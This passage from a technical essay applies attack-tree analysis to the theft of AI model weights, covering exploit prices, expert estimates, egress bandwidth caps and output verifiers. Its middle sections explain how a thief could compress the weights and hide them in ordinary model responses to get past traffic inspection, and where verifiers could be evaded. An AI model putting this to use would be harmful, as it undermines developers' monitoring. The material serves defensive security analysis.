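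Exploit prices are the closest thing to a market price for a leaf. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put individual zero-days at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the platform. SecurityWeek reported that the broker Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million, while its rivals Zerodium and Crowdfense listed maximums of $2.5 million and $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive said the rivals were probably paying more than their outdated public lists showed. ForkLog later gave Crowdfense's top offers as $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android phones.

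The highest of these offers are for flaws in smartphones, which a thief of weights may not need to break into. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed public price lists as of early 2026 and found that Crowdfense pays far less for flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet. The listed prices are also what a broker will pay the person who found the flaw, and an attacker who buys it from the broker presumably pays more.

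The price of a tool can also differ greatly from the cost of a step. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, but someone still has to plug it into the right machine. Prices go out of date quickly too. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test in which a browser flaw that publicly available AI models could not find in May 2026 cost $43 to find in July and $4 in September. Finding a flaw is only part of making an exploit, and d'Antoine's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) calls the future of the exploit market one of the most hotly debated topics in the field.

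In a red-team exercise, the owner authorises testers to attack its own systems. This is the most direct source for the detection attribute, because the testers face the same monitoring as a thief would. But exercises are expensive, so owners usually run few of them. If testers complete a bulk transfer unnoticed in two exercises out of four, the obvious estimate for T is 0.5, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. Testers also can't actually bribe or blackmail an employee, so exercises provide little evidence about leaf I.

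Incident records are more plentiful, but they rarely match the leaves. *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) disputes the common belief that figures get easier to find as steps get smaller. A company may know how often criminals skim bank cards at cash machines but not how often they use a particular skimming technique. The paper's method therefore lets the analyst enter figures at any level of the tree, along with comparisons such as "skimming is more frequent than physical attacks on cardholders". Software then searches for values that fit all the entries. If the entries contradict one another, it can identify the smallest conflicting set or find an approximate fit. A developer that had a figure for insider thefts in general could therefore attach it to the research cluster branch without first separating I from M.

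Incident records are worse for estimating detection, because they omit thefts that nobody noticed. Many national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based only on detected operations would make advanced attacks look rarer and less feasible than they are.

Old records may also describe conditions that no longer hold. AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reported that monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled in 2026.

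### When one step changes the next

Kordy and colleagues warn that the usual method of calculating probabilities from the leaves up fails if the steps depend on one another. In a theft they often do. For example, a thief with an administrator session may be able to switch off the alarm on large transfers, and a clumsy break-in on an inference host may put the security team on alert just before the transfer begins.

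The solution is to ask for conditional probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, in each of which the attacker has to complete a series of steps. For an attack with steps *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the probability of success is:

P(attack) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

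The vertical bar means "given that". Murray and colleagues asked their experts to estimate each step assuming the attacker had completed the one before. For the attack {S, T}, the question would be, "If a thief has stolen an administrator session unnoticed, what is the chance that the thief then completes the transfer unnoticed?"

The example gives T the same value, 0.5, however the thief reached the weights, so {S, T} has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the thief could use the stolen session to silence the alarm, raising T to 0.9, the probability would be 0.27. Giving a shared leaf a single value is a simplification, and an analyst with evidence that the route affects T should give it a different value in each attack.

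### Ranges, and how well experts judge them

A single number doesn't show how unsure an expert was about an estimate. In the study by Ellerby and colleagues, GCHQ experts instead marked an interval on a scale from 0 to 100, which they could widen if they were unsure. Their uncertainty about a step as a whole rose most with their uncertainty about its inherent difficulty, and second most with their uncertainty about how easily it would go unnoticed.

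Murray and colleagues asked for four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they fitted a PERT distribution, a curve with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m*, a maximum *b*, and this mean:

μ = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose exploiting the key service will most likely cost $400,000, but could cost anything from $200,000 to $1.5 million. The mean is then $550,000. Because costs can overrun by more than they can fall short, an analyst who adds up the most likely costs will tend to understate the average cost of an attack. To combine ranges, Murray and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and records the result. They took all the values in each run from one expert, which stops one expert's pessimism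 from cancelling out another's optimism.

The method takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each of the nine had to give 50 estimates for a single model of a ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cost labels may therefore vary more between experts than detection labels do.

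Ranges are useful only if the experts are well calibrated, meaning that their 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time. Murray and colleagues had no true values to check against, so they tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were hardly less confident when they disagreed with the group. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions for now.

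*Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) compared experts' judgements with known outcomes in four surveys of 271 people on different areas of cyber security. Neither experience nor self-rated knowledge correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with other experts did, with an average correlation of 0.407. This is a mild reason to trust RAND's scores for OC1 to OC3 more than those for OC4 and OC5, though experts who have all read the same incident reports could agree on a wrong answer.

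Another approach is to test the experts first. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) used Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do better on questions with known answers, such as how many new types of ransomware appeared in the past year. Training can also correct bias, but *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) notes that it is unclear how long experts stay accurate before they need retraining. For weight theft, there are few known outcomes on which to test or train experts. An expert who does well on ransomware questions may still be a poor judge of whether a guard would notice someone carrying a drive out of the building.

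## How file size and bandwidth limit the removal of weights

Only an expert can judge how hard it is to recruit an insider, but an analyst can work out part of leaf T, completing a bulk transfer unnoticed, from physical quantities. A transfer takes at least this long:

time = size / permitted outbound rate

Suppose the example developer's model is 2 terabytes and the developer's monitored exit allows 10 megabits a second. A byte is 8 bits, so the model is 16 trillion bits and would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, to transfer. At a gigabit a second, the transfer would take less than four and a half hours.

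A longer transfer gives the defender more chances to notice. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing on each day, independently of the other days, a thief completes a transfer of *D* days unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*D*. The example's label of 0.5 for T corresponds to a daily chance of about 3.7%, which gives these results at other rates:

| Permitted rate (megabits a second) | Transfer time (days) | Probability of finishing unnoticed |
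|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 37 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 185 | 0.001 |

Doubling the duration of the transfer squares the probability that it goes unnoticed. The result also depends heavily on *p*, which is still a matter of judgement. If *p* were 1%, the thief would have an 83% chance of completing the 18.5-day transfer unnoticed.

A constant daily chance of detection is a simplification, since a slower transfer may attract less attention. If the daily chance were proportional to the transfer rate, the total risk of detection would hardly depend on speed, and a lower rate limit would only give the defender more time. That time is still useful because, as Rinberg and colleagues point out, a response team may be able to interrupt a leak that takes days or weeks.

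### How low the limit can go

A cap on outbound data works even if nobody recognises the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no attack can steal more than that. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* reports that the AI developer had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place by May 2025. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until removing weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for caps enforced in hardware.

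The cap can't be lower than what customers need to receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day. A thief who used the full capacity of a channel that size could remove the example's model in two days.

Compressing the text allows a tighter cap. The developer can keep copies of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on both sides of the exit. The inner servers send only the information that the outer copy needs to reconstruct the answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of its size this way without changing a word, and reduced answers to about 3% of their size by having the model rewrite them more briefly. Compression to a tenth would reduce the estimated terabyte a day to 100 gigabytes, or about 9 megabits a second, which is close to the limit in the example.

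Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) went further and proposed capping the total output over a model's whole life. Its example is a hypothetical model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a 100,000-token book for everyone on Earth. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. An experiment with small models got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. The paper gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

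### What a thief gains by compressing the weights

Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes a way to shrink a language model by 22% without losing quality, which would cut the example's transfer from 18.5 days to 14.4. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues studied how much smaller the file could get if the thief accepted some loss of quality and repaired the model afterwards.

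Their thief has already compromised an inference server and can read the decrypted weights, but has no physical access. The defender allows only as much bandwidth as customers need and inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the data in ordinary responses to accounts that the thief controls. The transfer then takes this many days:

*D* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction that remains after compression. *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The probability of success is (1 − *p*)^*D*, as before, with *p* set at 0.1% a day.

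Brown and colleagues based their figures on GPT-4, assuming 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 terabytes), compression to 1/32, at most 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of at most 0.1. With those maximum values, the formula gives:

| What an average user receives each day | Full-size weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
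| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

For text alone, compression raises the probability of success from 0.2% to 83%. The type of output matters even more than compression, so Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that send finished images, voice and video to users. That would leave only a text-sized channel leading out from the weights. Their model leaves out two factors that would help the defender. Heavier activity may be easier to detect, and someone might notice the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers.

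The loss in quality from compression is less certain. Companies that compress models to run them cheaply need the compressed model to work immediately, whereas a thief can retrain it first. Brown and colleagues replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, then retrained the restored model. They measured the loss in quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

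| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction in size | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost little at 14-fold compression, rounded up to 16 in the paper. The larger one lost 22 points at only 11-fold, but it was retrained on 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so the results are not directly comparable. Neither test shows that the 32-fold compression in the timing table is possible without a serious loss of quality.

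The paper also suggests that larger models are easier to compress, perhaps 160-fold for Llama-3-70B. That figure is based on how closely the restored weights matched the originals. The team did not run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, so it is not known how well they would work. An earlier version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* by Brown and Mazeika, claimed compression of only up to 16-fold.

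Even 16-fold compression would cut the example's transfer time from 18.5 days to 28 hours and raise the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.96. The probability of {S, T} would then rise from 0.15 to 0.29, overtaking the 0.25 for the partner's copy. The 0.5 label is therefore right only if the thief moves the full-size file. The analyst also has to decide how degraded a copy can be and still count as "usable" at the root.

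### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One was extra training that made the model 3–10% harder to compress. If that means a file up to 10% larger, it would add less than three hours to the 28-hour transfer.

Another defence regularly transforms the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The team found that a thief could convert the pieces back to a common form, and easily recovered useful weights for one layer. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but the team still concluded that the defence is not enough on its own.

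They were most positive about a watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is far fewer than the billion tokens they used to repair a compressed model, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can help an owner trace a theft, but it does not lower the probability on T.

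### Checking outputs for hidden data

Data hidden in a response changes the text, and a developer can check for that. Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a separate, trusted server should re-run a random sample of responses. To choose each token (a word or part of one), a language model calculates the probabilities of the possible tokens and picks one using random numbers. If the developer records the seed that generates those numbers, a second run should pick the same token, except where rounding differences change the choice. The server estimates the probability that an honest run would produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. It can check a whole response in one pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it.

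The verifier limits how much a thief can hide in the model's output without being flagged. If it would accept any of *k* tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, so a position where it would accept only one token can carry nothing. Suppose one position in 50 allows two tokens and the rest allow one, a simplification based on the paper's measurements. A thousand tokens could then hide at most 20 bits, compared with about 16,000 if nobody checked.

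The team tested four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest model, they found that a thief who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity. That slows the theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that produces a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another. If the rate is per token, the first figure means wrongly flagging one token in 100 and the second means one in 10,000, a large difference for a service with that much output.

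If all the traffic in the example were model output, a 200-fold slowdown would increase the time needed to remove the weights from 18.5 days to about ten years. At that slower rate, a thief who compressed the weights 16-fold would need about 230 days.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The intruder has not compromised the verifier, and cannot use it as another way out.
- The log records every message and seed correctly, and nobody can alter it unnoticed.
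- The intruder cannot predict which responses the verifier will check, or influence the random numbers.
- No data leaves through side channels, such as the timing of messages.

The first is hard to meet, because someone who can take over an inference server may also be able to take over the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on separate equipment that is almost entirely cut off from other systems. The check only detects hidden data, so someone still has to respond when it flags something.

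The 0.5% figure comes from ordinary prompts, but a thief can write prompts designed to leave more tokens open. The team did not determine how much that would help. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by using a smaller one to draft its text. This technique may leave more room for hidden data.

The verifier checks only text from the inference hosts, so it would not slow a thief who sends the file from the storage bucket. A developer who adopted it would have to split T into two leaves, one for each route.

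### Routes that a bandwidth limit does not affect

Neither {I, M} nor {P} contains T. An insider can carry 2 terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive, however slow the network is. Redwood Research proposed a data center with a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves, and considered it a big win if thieves had to steal the weights physically. The partner's copy leaves through the partner's network, where the developer's cap does not apply.

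Authorised transfers are harder to deal with because the developer needs them. The developer must send weights to new data centers, partners and backup systems, and a link that takes 18.5 days is of little use for that. If it keeps a 10-gigabit-per-second link for these transfers, a thief who hijacks it can move the 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a malicious or compromised individual developer who uses valid credentials to send complete checkpoints to outside storage.

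They also describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from the service that stores it and then needs only the key from the main system. A 256-bit key takes 26 microseconds to cross a 10-megabit link.

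## Calculating the cheapest and likeliest attacks

With a cost and a probability on every leaf, an analyst can work out which of the five thefts is cheapest and which is most likely to succeed. This tree is small enough to list the minimal attacks and calculate the cost and probability of each. A large tree can have far too many to list, so the usual method works from the leaves up to the root, calculating one value at each gate.

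### One operator for each gate

Mauw and Oostdijk published the general scheme in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), and Budde and Stoelinga restate it. The analyst picks two operators, ▽ for OR gates and △ for AND gates. For cost, ▽ takes the minimum, because a thief who needs only one of several options can choose the cheapest. △ adds, because a thief who needs every step has to pay for all of them. The value of the tree depends on its minimal attacks:

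value(tree) = ▽ (over every minimal attack *A*) △ (over every leaf *a* in *A*) value(*a*)

For cost, this means adding up each minimal attack and taking the smallest total. Other attributes need other operators:

| What the analyst wants | OR (▽) | AND (△) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | min | + |
| Shortest time, one step after another | min | + |
| Shortest time, all steps at once | min | max |
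| Lowest skill that is enough | min | max |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | max | × |

Skill takes the maximum at an AND gate because the team has to include someone good enough for its hardest step.

Working gate by gate gives the same answer as the definition if no leaf has two parents and △ distributes over ▽:

*x* △ (*y* ▽ *z*) = (*x* △ *y*) ▽ (*x* △ *z*)

For cost, addition distributes over taking the minimum, so *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). If the transfer costs $200,000 however the thief gets in, the analyst can pick the cheaper way in before or after adding that sum. The analyst can therefore discard the more expensive option at each OR gate, because nothing higher in the tree could make it the better choice. The amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Some questions have no pair of operators with this property. Budde and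 Stoelinga give the example of a defender's cost of stopping every attack, which would need + at OR gates and min at AND gates.

### Working through the example

These are the results of applying the three main pairs to the example, with costs in thousands of dollars:

| Node | Cost | Skill | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the file: OR(S, C) | 100 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Read it in plain form: OR(S, E) | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
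| Storage branch: both of these and T | 600 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Inference host: AND(H, T) | 800 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Research cluster: AND(I, M) | 1,000 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Partner: P | 700 | 2 | 0.25 |
| **Root** | **600** | **2** | **0.25** |

The root cost of $600,000 is wrong, as a list of the minimal attacks shows:

| Minimal attack | Cost | Skill | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S, T} | 500 | 3 | 0.15 |
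| {C, E, T} | 700 | 4 | 0.06 |
| {H, T} | 800 | 4 | 0.15 |
| {I, M} | 1,000 | 3 | 0.14 |
| {P} | 700 | 2 | 0.25 |

The cheapest theft costs $500,000. The gate-by-gate method selects C as the cheaper way to reach the file and S as the cheaper way to read it, so it adds the costs of both. But S, the stolen administrator session, also lets the thief reach the file, which makes C unnecessary. The calculation at each gate includes only what lies below that gate, so it cannot account for a leaf that also serves a neighbouring gate.

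For the same reason, the storage branch's probability comes out as 0.09 instead of 0.15. The root's 0.25 is right only because stealing the partner's copy has a higher probability of success than either figure. Adding a step's cost twice can only raise the apparent cost of an attack, and multiplying by its probability twice can only lower the apparent chance of success, so the mistake makes the developer look safer than it is.

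The simple method calculates the required skill correctly even when the tree has shared leaves, because a team that needs a level 3 specialist for two steps still needs only level 3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) prove in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* that the method remains correct whenever repeating a value changes nothing and adding an unnecessary step never improves the result. The lowest required skill meets both conditions, and so does the shortest time when all steps run at once.

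The cheapest attack is {S, T}, but the most likely to succeed is {P}, with a probability of 0.25. A thief with $500,000 can afford only {S, T}, but for another $200,000 could target the partner's copy, which offers a much better chance of success and requires less skill.

### The chance that any attack succeeds

The 0.25 is the probability of the best single attack. A developer may also want to know the chance that at least one attack works if thieves try every step once, independently of the others. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of completed steps that achieve the goal. With eight leaves there are 256 combinations, and 199 of them succeed.

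Budde and Stoelinga's 2021 formula adds up the probabilities of only those combinations that are minimal attacks. It gives 0.03 for the example because it leaves out all cases where a thief completes more steps than necessary. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues corrected the sum to include all successful combinations.

There is a shortcut for this tree. Reaching and reading the file requires (S or C) and (S or E), which is the same as S or (C and E). The whole tree can therefore take this form:

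Root = OR( AND( T, OR( S, H, AND(C, E) ) ), AND(I, M), P )

Each leaf now appears once, and the calculation is short:

1. C and E both succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.
2. At least one of S, H and that pair succeeds with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.88) = 0.5688.
3. The transfer also has to succeed, which gives 0.5 × 0.5688 = 0.2844.
4. The chance that at least one of this group, {I, M} and {P} succeeds is 1 − (0.7156 × 0.86 × 0.75) = 0.538.

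Treating the five minimal attacks as independent would give a probability of 1 − (0.85 × 0.94 × 0.85 × 0.86 × 0.75) = 0.562 that at least one succeeds. That is too high because three of the attacks rely on the same transfer and all fail if it fails.

Even 0.538 is a poor estimate for any one thief. Trying all eight steps would cost $3.3 million, but an attacker in RAND's OC3 class spends at most $1 million on an operation. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, when a failed one could alert the developer and make the others less likely to succeed.

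The same arithmetic can be applied to ratings that are not probabilities, but the result will not be a probability either. *strideSEA* (2025) describes a method that converts ratings of Low, Medium and High into numbers and combines them. It warns that a result of 0.88 does not mean an 88% chance and is useful only for comparison with other attacks rated in the same way. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) uses a standard questionnaire that rates likelihood from 0 to 9, and calculates scores of 5.875 for one attacker's goal and 2.366 for another. An analyst can conclude that the first goal is the greater worry, but not that it is two and a half times as likely.

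### Why shared leaves make the problem hard

Rewriting the formula removed the shared leaves from the example, but most large trees can't be simplified this way. Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard. A fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every case of any of them.

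The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Suppose the formula has *n* variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* or not *y*". To turn it into an attack tree, one can draw two leaves for each variable, "*x* is true" and "*x* is false". The root is an AND gate with two kinds of children:

- for each variable, an OR gate over its two leaves;
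- for each condition, an OR gate over the leaves that would satisfy it.

Every successful attack needs at least *n* leaves, one for each variable. An attack with exactly *n* leaves exists only if the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding the smallest attack would also solve the formula quickly. The problem is hard because leaves are shared, so each one can appear under several conditions as well as under its own variable.

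In practice, the amount of computation depends more on the number of shared leaves than on the size of the tree. Budde and Stoelinga cite an earlier method by Kordy and Wideł in which computation grows exponentially only with the number of shared leaves, and the example has two.

### Binary decision diagrams

Budde and Stoelinga's own method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions. Each question is about one leaf, and whether the thief does that step. Each answer leads to another question or to a final result, success or failure. The diagram merges paths that would continue identically, which often keeps it small.

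The analyst then works back from the verdicts. Success costs nothing more and failure costs infinity. At each question, the remaining cost is whichever is lower, the cost after answering "no", or the cost after "yes" plus the price of the step. If the questions in the example come in the order T, S, H, C, E, I, M, P, the diagram has just eight of them. From the last question to the first, in thousands of dollars, the calculation is:

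| Does the thief do… | Remaining cost if not | Remaining cost if so | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, the partner's copy? | ∞ | 700 | 700 |
| M, after recruiting an insider? | 700 | 100 | 100 |
| I, recruiting an insider? | 700 | 900 + 100 | 700 |
| E, after obtaining the credential? | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| C, the storage credential? | 700 | 100 + 400 | 500 |
| H, code on a host? | 500 | 600 | 500 |
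| S, the administrator session? | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| T, the transfer? | 700 | 200 + 300 | 500 |

The result is $500,000, which is correct. Each route through the diagram tests S only once, so its cost cannot be counted twice. To find the most likely attack, the analyst replaces the minimum with the maximum and addition with multiplication, and assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure.

A standard algorithm for finding the shortest paths through a network can also find the *k* cheapest attacks in the diagram. This list is more useful than the cheapest attack alone, because a thief may avoid that attack for reasons the tree does not record. In the example, {C, E, T} and {P} tie as the second cheapest attacks at $700,000.

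A diagram can still grow exponentially with the number of leaves. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so software uses rules of thumb. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also show how to reduce the work by splitting the tree into modules, each of which connects to the rest only through its top node. The analyst can solve a module separately and replace it with a single leaf that holds the result.

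In the example, the research cluster branch is a module, but the storage branch is not, because it shares T with the inference hosts. Under the same rule, a single figure for P is enough to describe a partner's copy only if the partner's tree has no leaf in common with the developer's. If both companies use the same login provider, one break-in there could serve several branches, and that figure would not show the connection.

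### Steps that have to happen in order

The order of the thief's steps does not affect the cost of an attack or the skill it requires, so an analyst can treat an ordered AND gate as a plain one when calculating either. Calculating time, however, requires a third operator, addition, for steps that must follow one another.

Suppose the thief in {C, E, T} needs 5 days to obtain the storage credential, 30 days to defeat the key service, and 18.5 days to transfer the encrypted file. Done one after another, these steps take 53.5 days. But once the thief has the credential, they can transfer the file while working on the key service, so the theft takes only 5 + max(30, 18.5) = 35 days. A developer that assumed a strict sequence would overestimate the time it had to notice the theft by 18.5 days.

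For a tree without shared leaves, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues calculate such times gate by gate with the three operators. Decision diagrams don't record the order of steps, so they don't work without modification on trees that have both ordered steps and shared leaves. General-purpose methods can handle those trees, but they are slow.

### Cost against probability or damage

Picking only the cheapest attack or only the one most likely to succeed hides the trade-off between cost and probability. A Pareto front keeps every attack that no other attack beats on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Of the five minimal attacks, only {S, T} and {P} are on the front. The other three cost at least as much as {P} and are less likely to succeed.

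A thief may also pay for more steps than one attack needs, in order to have a second chance if something fails. Some of the best plans at different budgets are:

| Budget ($ thousand) | Steps the thief tries | Chance that some attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | S, T | 0.15 |
| 700 | P | 0.25 |
| 1,200 | S, T, P | 0.36 |
| 1,800 | S, H, T, P | 0.44 |
| 3,300 | All eight | 0.54 |

No plan costing up to $1 million has a better than 0.25 chance of success, so the relevant figure for an OC3 team is 0.25, not 0.54. In these plans, the thief pays for every step in advance and tries each one once. A thief who instead tried the partner first could save the rest of the money if that worked.

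Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, apply the same idea to the damage an attack does. Their first example is a factory. A cyberattack that costs the attacker 1 unit stops production, which does $200,000 of damage. Alternatively, the attacker can force a door for 2 units and plant a bomb for 3, which destroys a robot and stops production, for $310,000 in total. Forcing the door does $10,000 of damage even if nothing else happens. The front has four points:

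| Attack | Cost | Damage ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattack | 1 | 200 |
| Cyberattack and forced door | 3 | 210 |
| Forced door and bomb | 5 | 310 |

The method counts damage at any node, so it includes attacks that never reach the root. This also suits weight theft, because even if the developer interrupts the transfer before a thief gets the model, a thief with an administrator session may have read or altered much else.

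Counting damage inside the tree makes it harder to discard options early. Planting the bomb costs 3 units and does no damage by itself, so an ordinary comparison of cost and damage would discard it before reaching the gate where it contributes to damage. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga therefore keep a third value for each partial attack, which records whether it has achieved the node. The problem is NP-complete even without shared leaves, because choosing damaging steps within a budget includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The front can also be very large. If *n* leaves under an OR gate each have equal cost and damage, with values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all 2*ⁿ* combinations are on it.

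The calculation is still fast on realistic trees. One case study uses a tree with 22 leaves for attacks on a wireless network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. Checking all of the roughly 4 million combinations of leaves took 34 hours, while the gate-by-gate method took 0.044 seconds. When probabilities were added to the leaves, every attack on the front that did any damage included a leak by an insider.

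Another case study, an attack on a data server, had shared leaves. The team translated it into an integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem, which cut the solving time from 80 seconds to 0.38. Five damaging attacks were on the front, and a search for minimal attacks would have found only one of them. The team left trees with both shared leaves and probabilities as an open problem. The weights example is such a tree in its original form, but it has only eight leaves, so it is small enough to check in full.

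### Ranges and fuzzy values

All these methods treat the labels as exact, which they rarely are. The simplest remedy is to give each leaf a lowest and highest value and calculate the root twice, once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this gives correct bounds, because raising the cost of a leaf can never make the cheapest attack cheaper.

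Suppose S could cost between $200,000 and $600,000, T between $100,000 and $300,000, and P between $500,000 and $1 million. The cheapest attack is {S, T} at $300,000 with the low values, and {C, E, T} at $800,000 with the high values. The cost range alone doesn't show that the attack the developer should worry about changes.

*Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which give every possible value a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. For example, confidence in the cost of exploiting the key service could rise from 0 at $200,000 to 1 at $400,000 and fall back to 0 at $1.5 million. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to 1. A combination of values gets the lowest confidence of any value in it, and a result gets the highest confidence of any combination that produces it.

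The order of the calculation matters, as a bank robbery example in the paper shows. The robbers can sneak in, which takes no time in this version, or break in, which takes 5 minutes. Opening the vault takes either 50 or 60 minutes, both equally plausible, so the quickest robbery takes 50 or 60 minutes. If the analyst first works out a fuzzy time for each minimal attack and then compares the two, the result also includes a spurious 55 minutes. It comes from comparing a sneak-in where the vault takes 60 minutes with a break-in where it takes 50, although the vault's opening time must be the same in both attacks.

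Dang and colleagues prove that working gate by gate avoids this error in a tree without shared leaves. The method can't avoid it when leaves are shared, and decision diagrams don't help because they rely on a distributive law that fuzzy numbers break. The team left that case unsolved. The rewritten weights example avoids the problem because each leaf appears once. For trees with shared leaves, an analyst can use Monte Carlo sampling, since each run draws ordinary numbers that a decision diagram can handle.

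### Which leaf's error would change the decision

Ranges show how uncertain the answer is, but not which label deserves more work. To find that out, an analyst can change one label at a time until a different attack comes out on top. The example has these thresholds, with costs in thousands of dollars:

| Leaf | Cost label | Cheapest attack changes if cost is | Probability label | Likeliest attack changes if probability is |
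|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 300 | above 500 | 0.3 | above 0.5 |
| C | 100 | never | 0.6 | never |
| E | 400 | below 200 | 0.2 | above 0.83 |
| T | 200 | above 400 | 0.5 | above 0.83 |
| H | 600 | below 300 | 0.3 | above 0.5 |
| I | 900 | below 400 | 0.2 | above 0.36 |
| M | 100 | never | 0.7 | never |
| P | 700 | below 500 | 0.25 | below 0.15 |

No error in C or M alone can change which target is cheapest or which is likeliest, so there is little point in asking experts to refine those labels. The smallest error that would change a result is in the cost of P. If the true cost were 29% below the label, the partner's copy would be the cheapest target as well as the likeliest.

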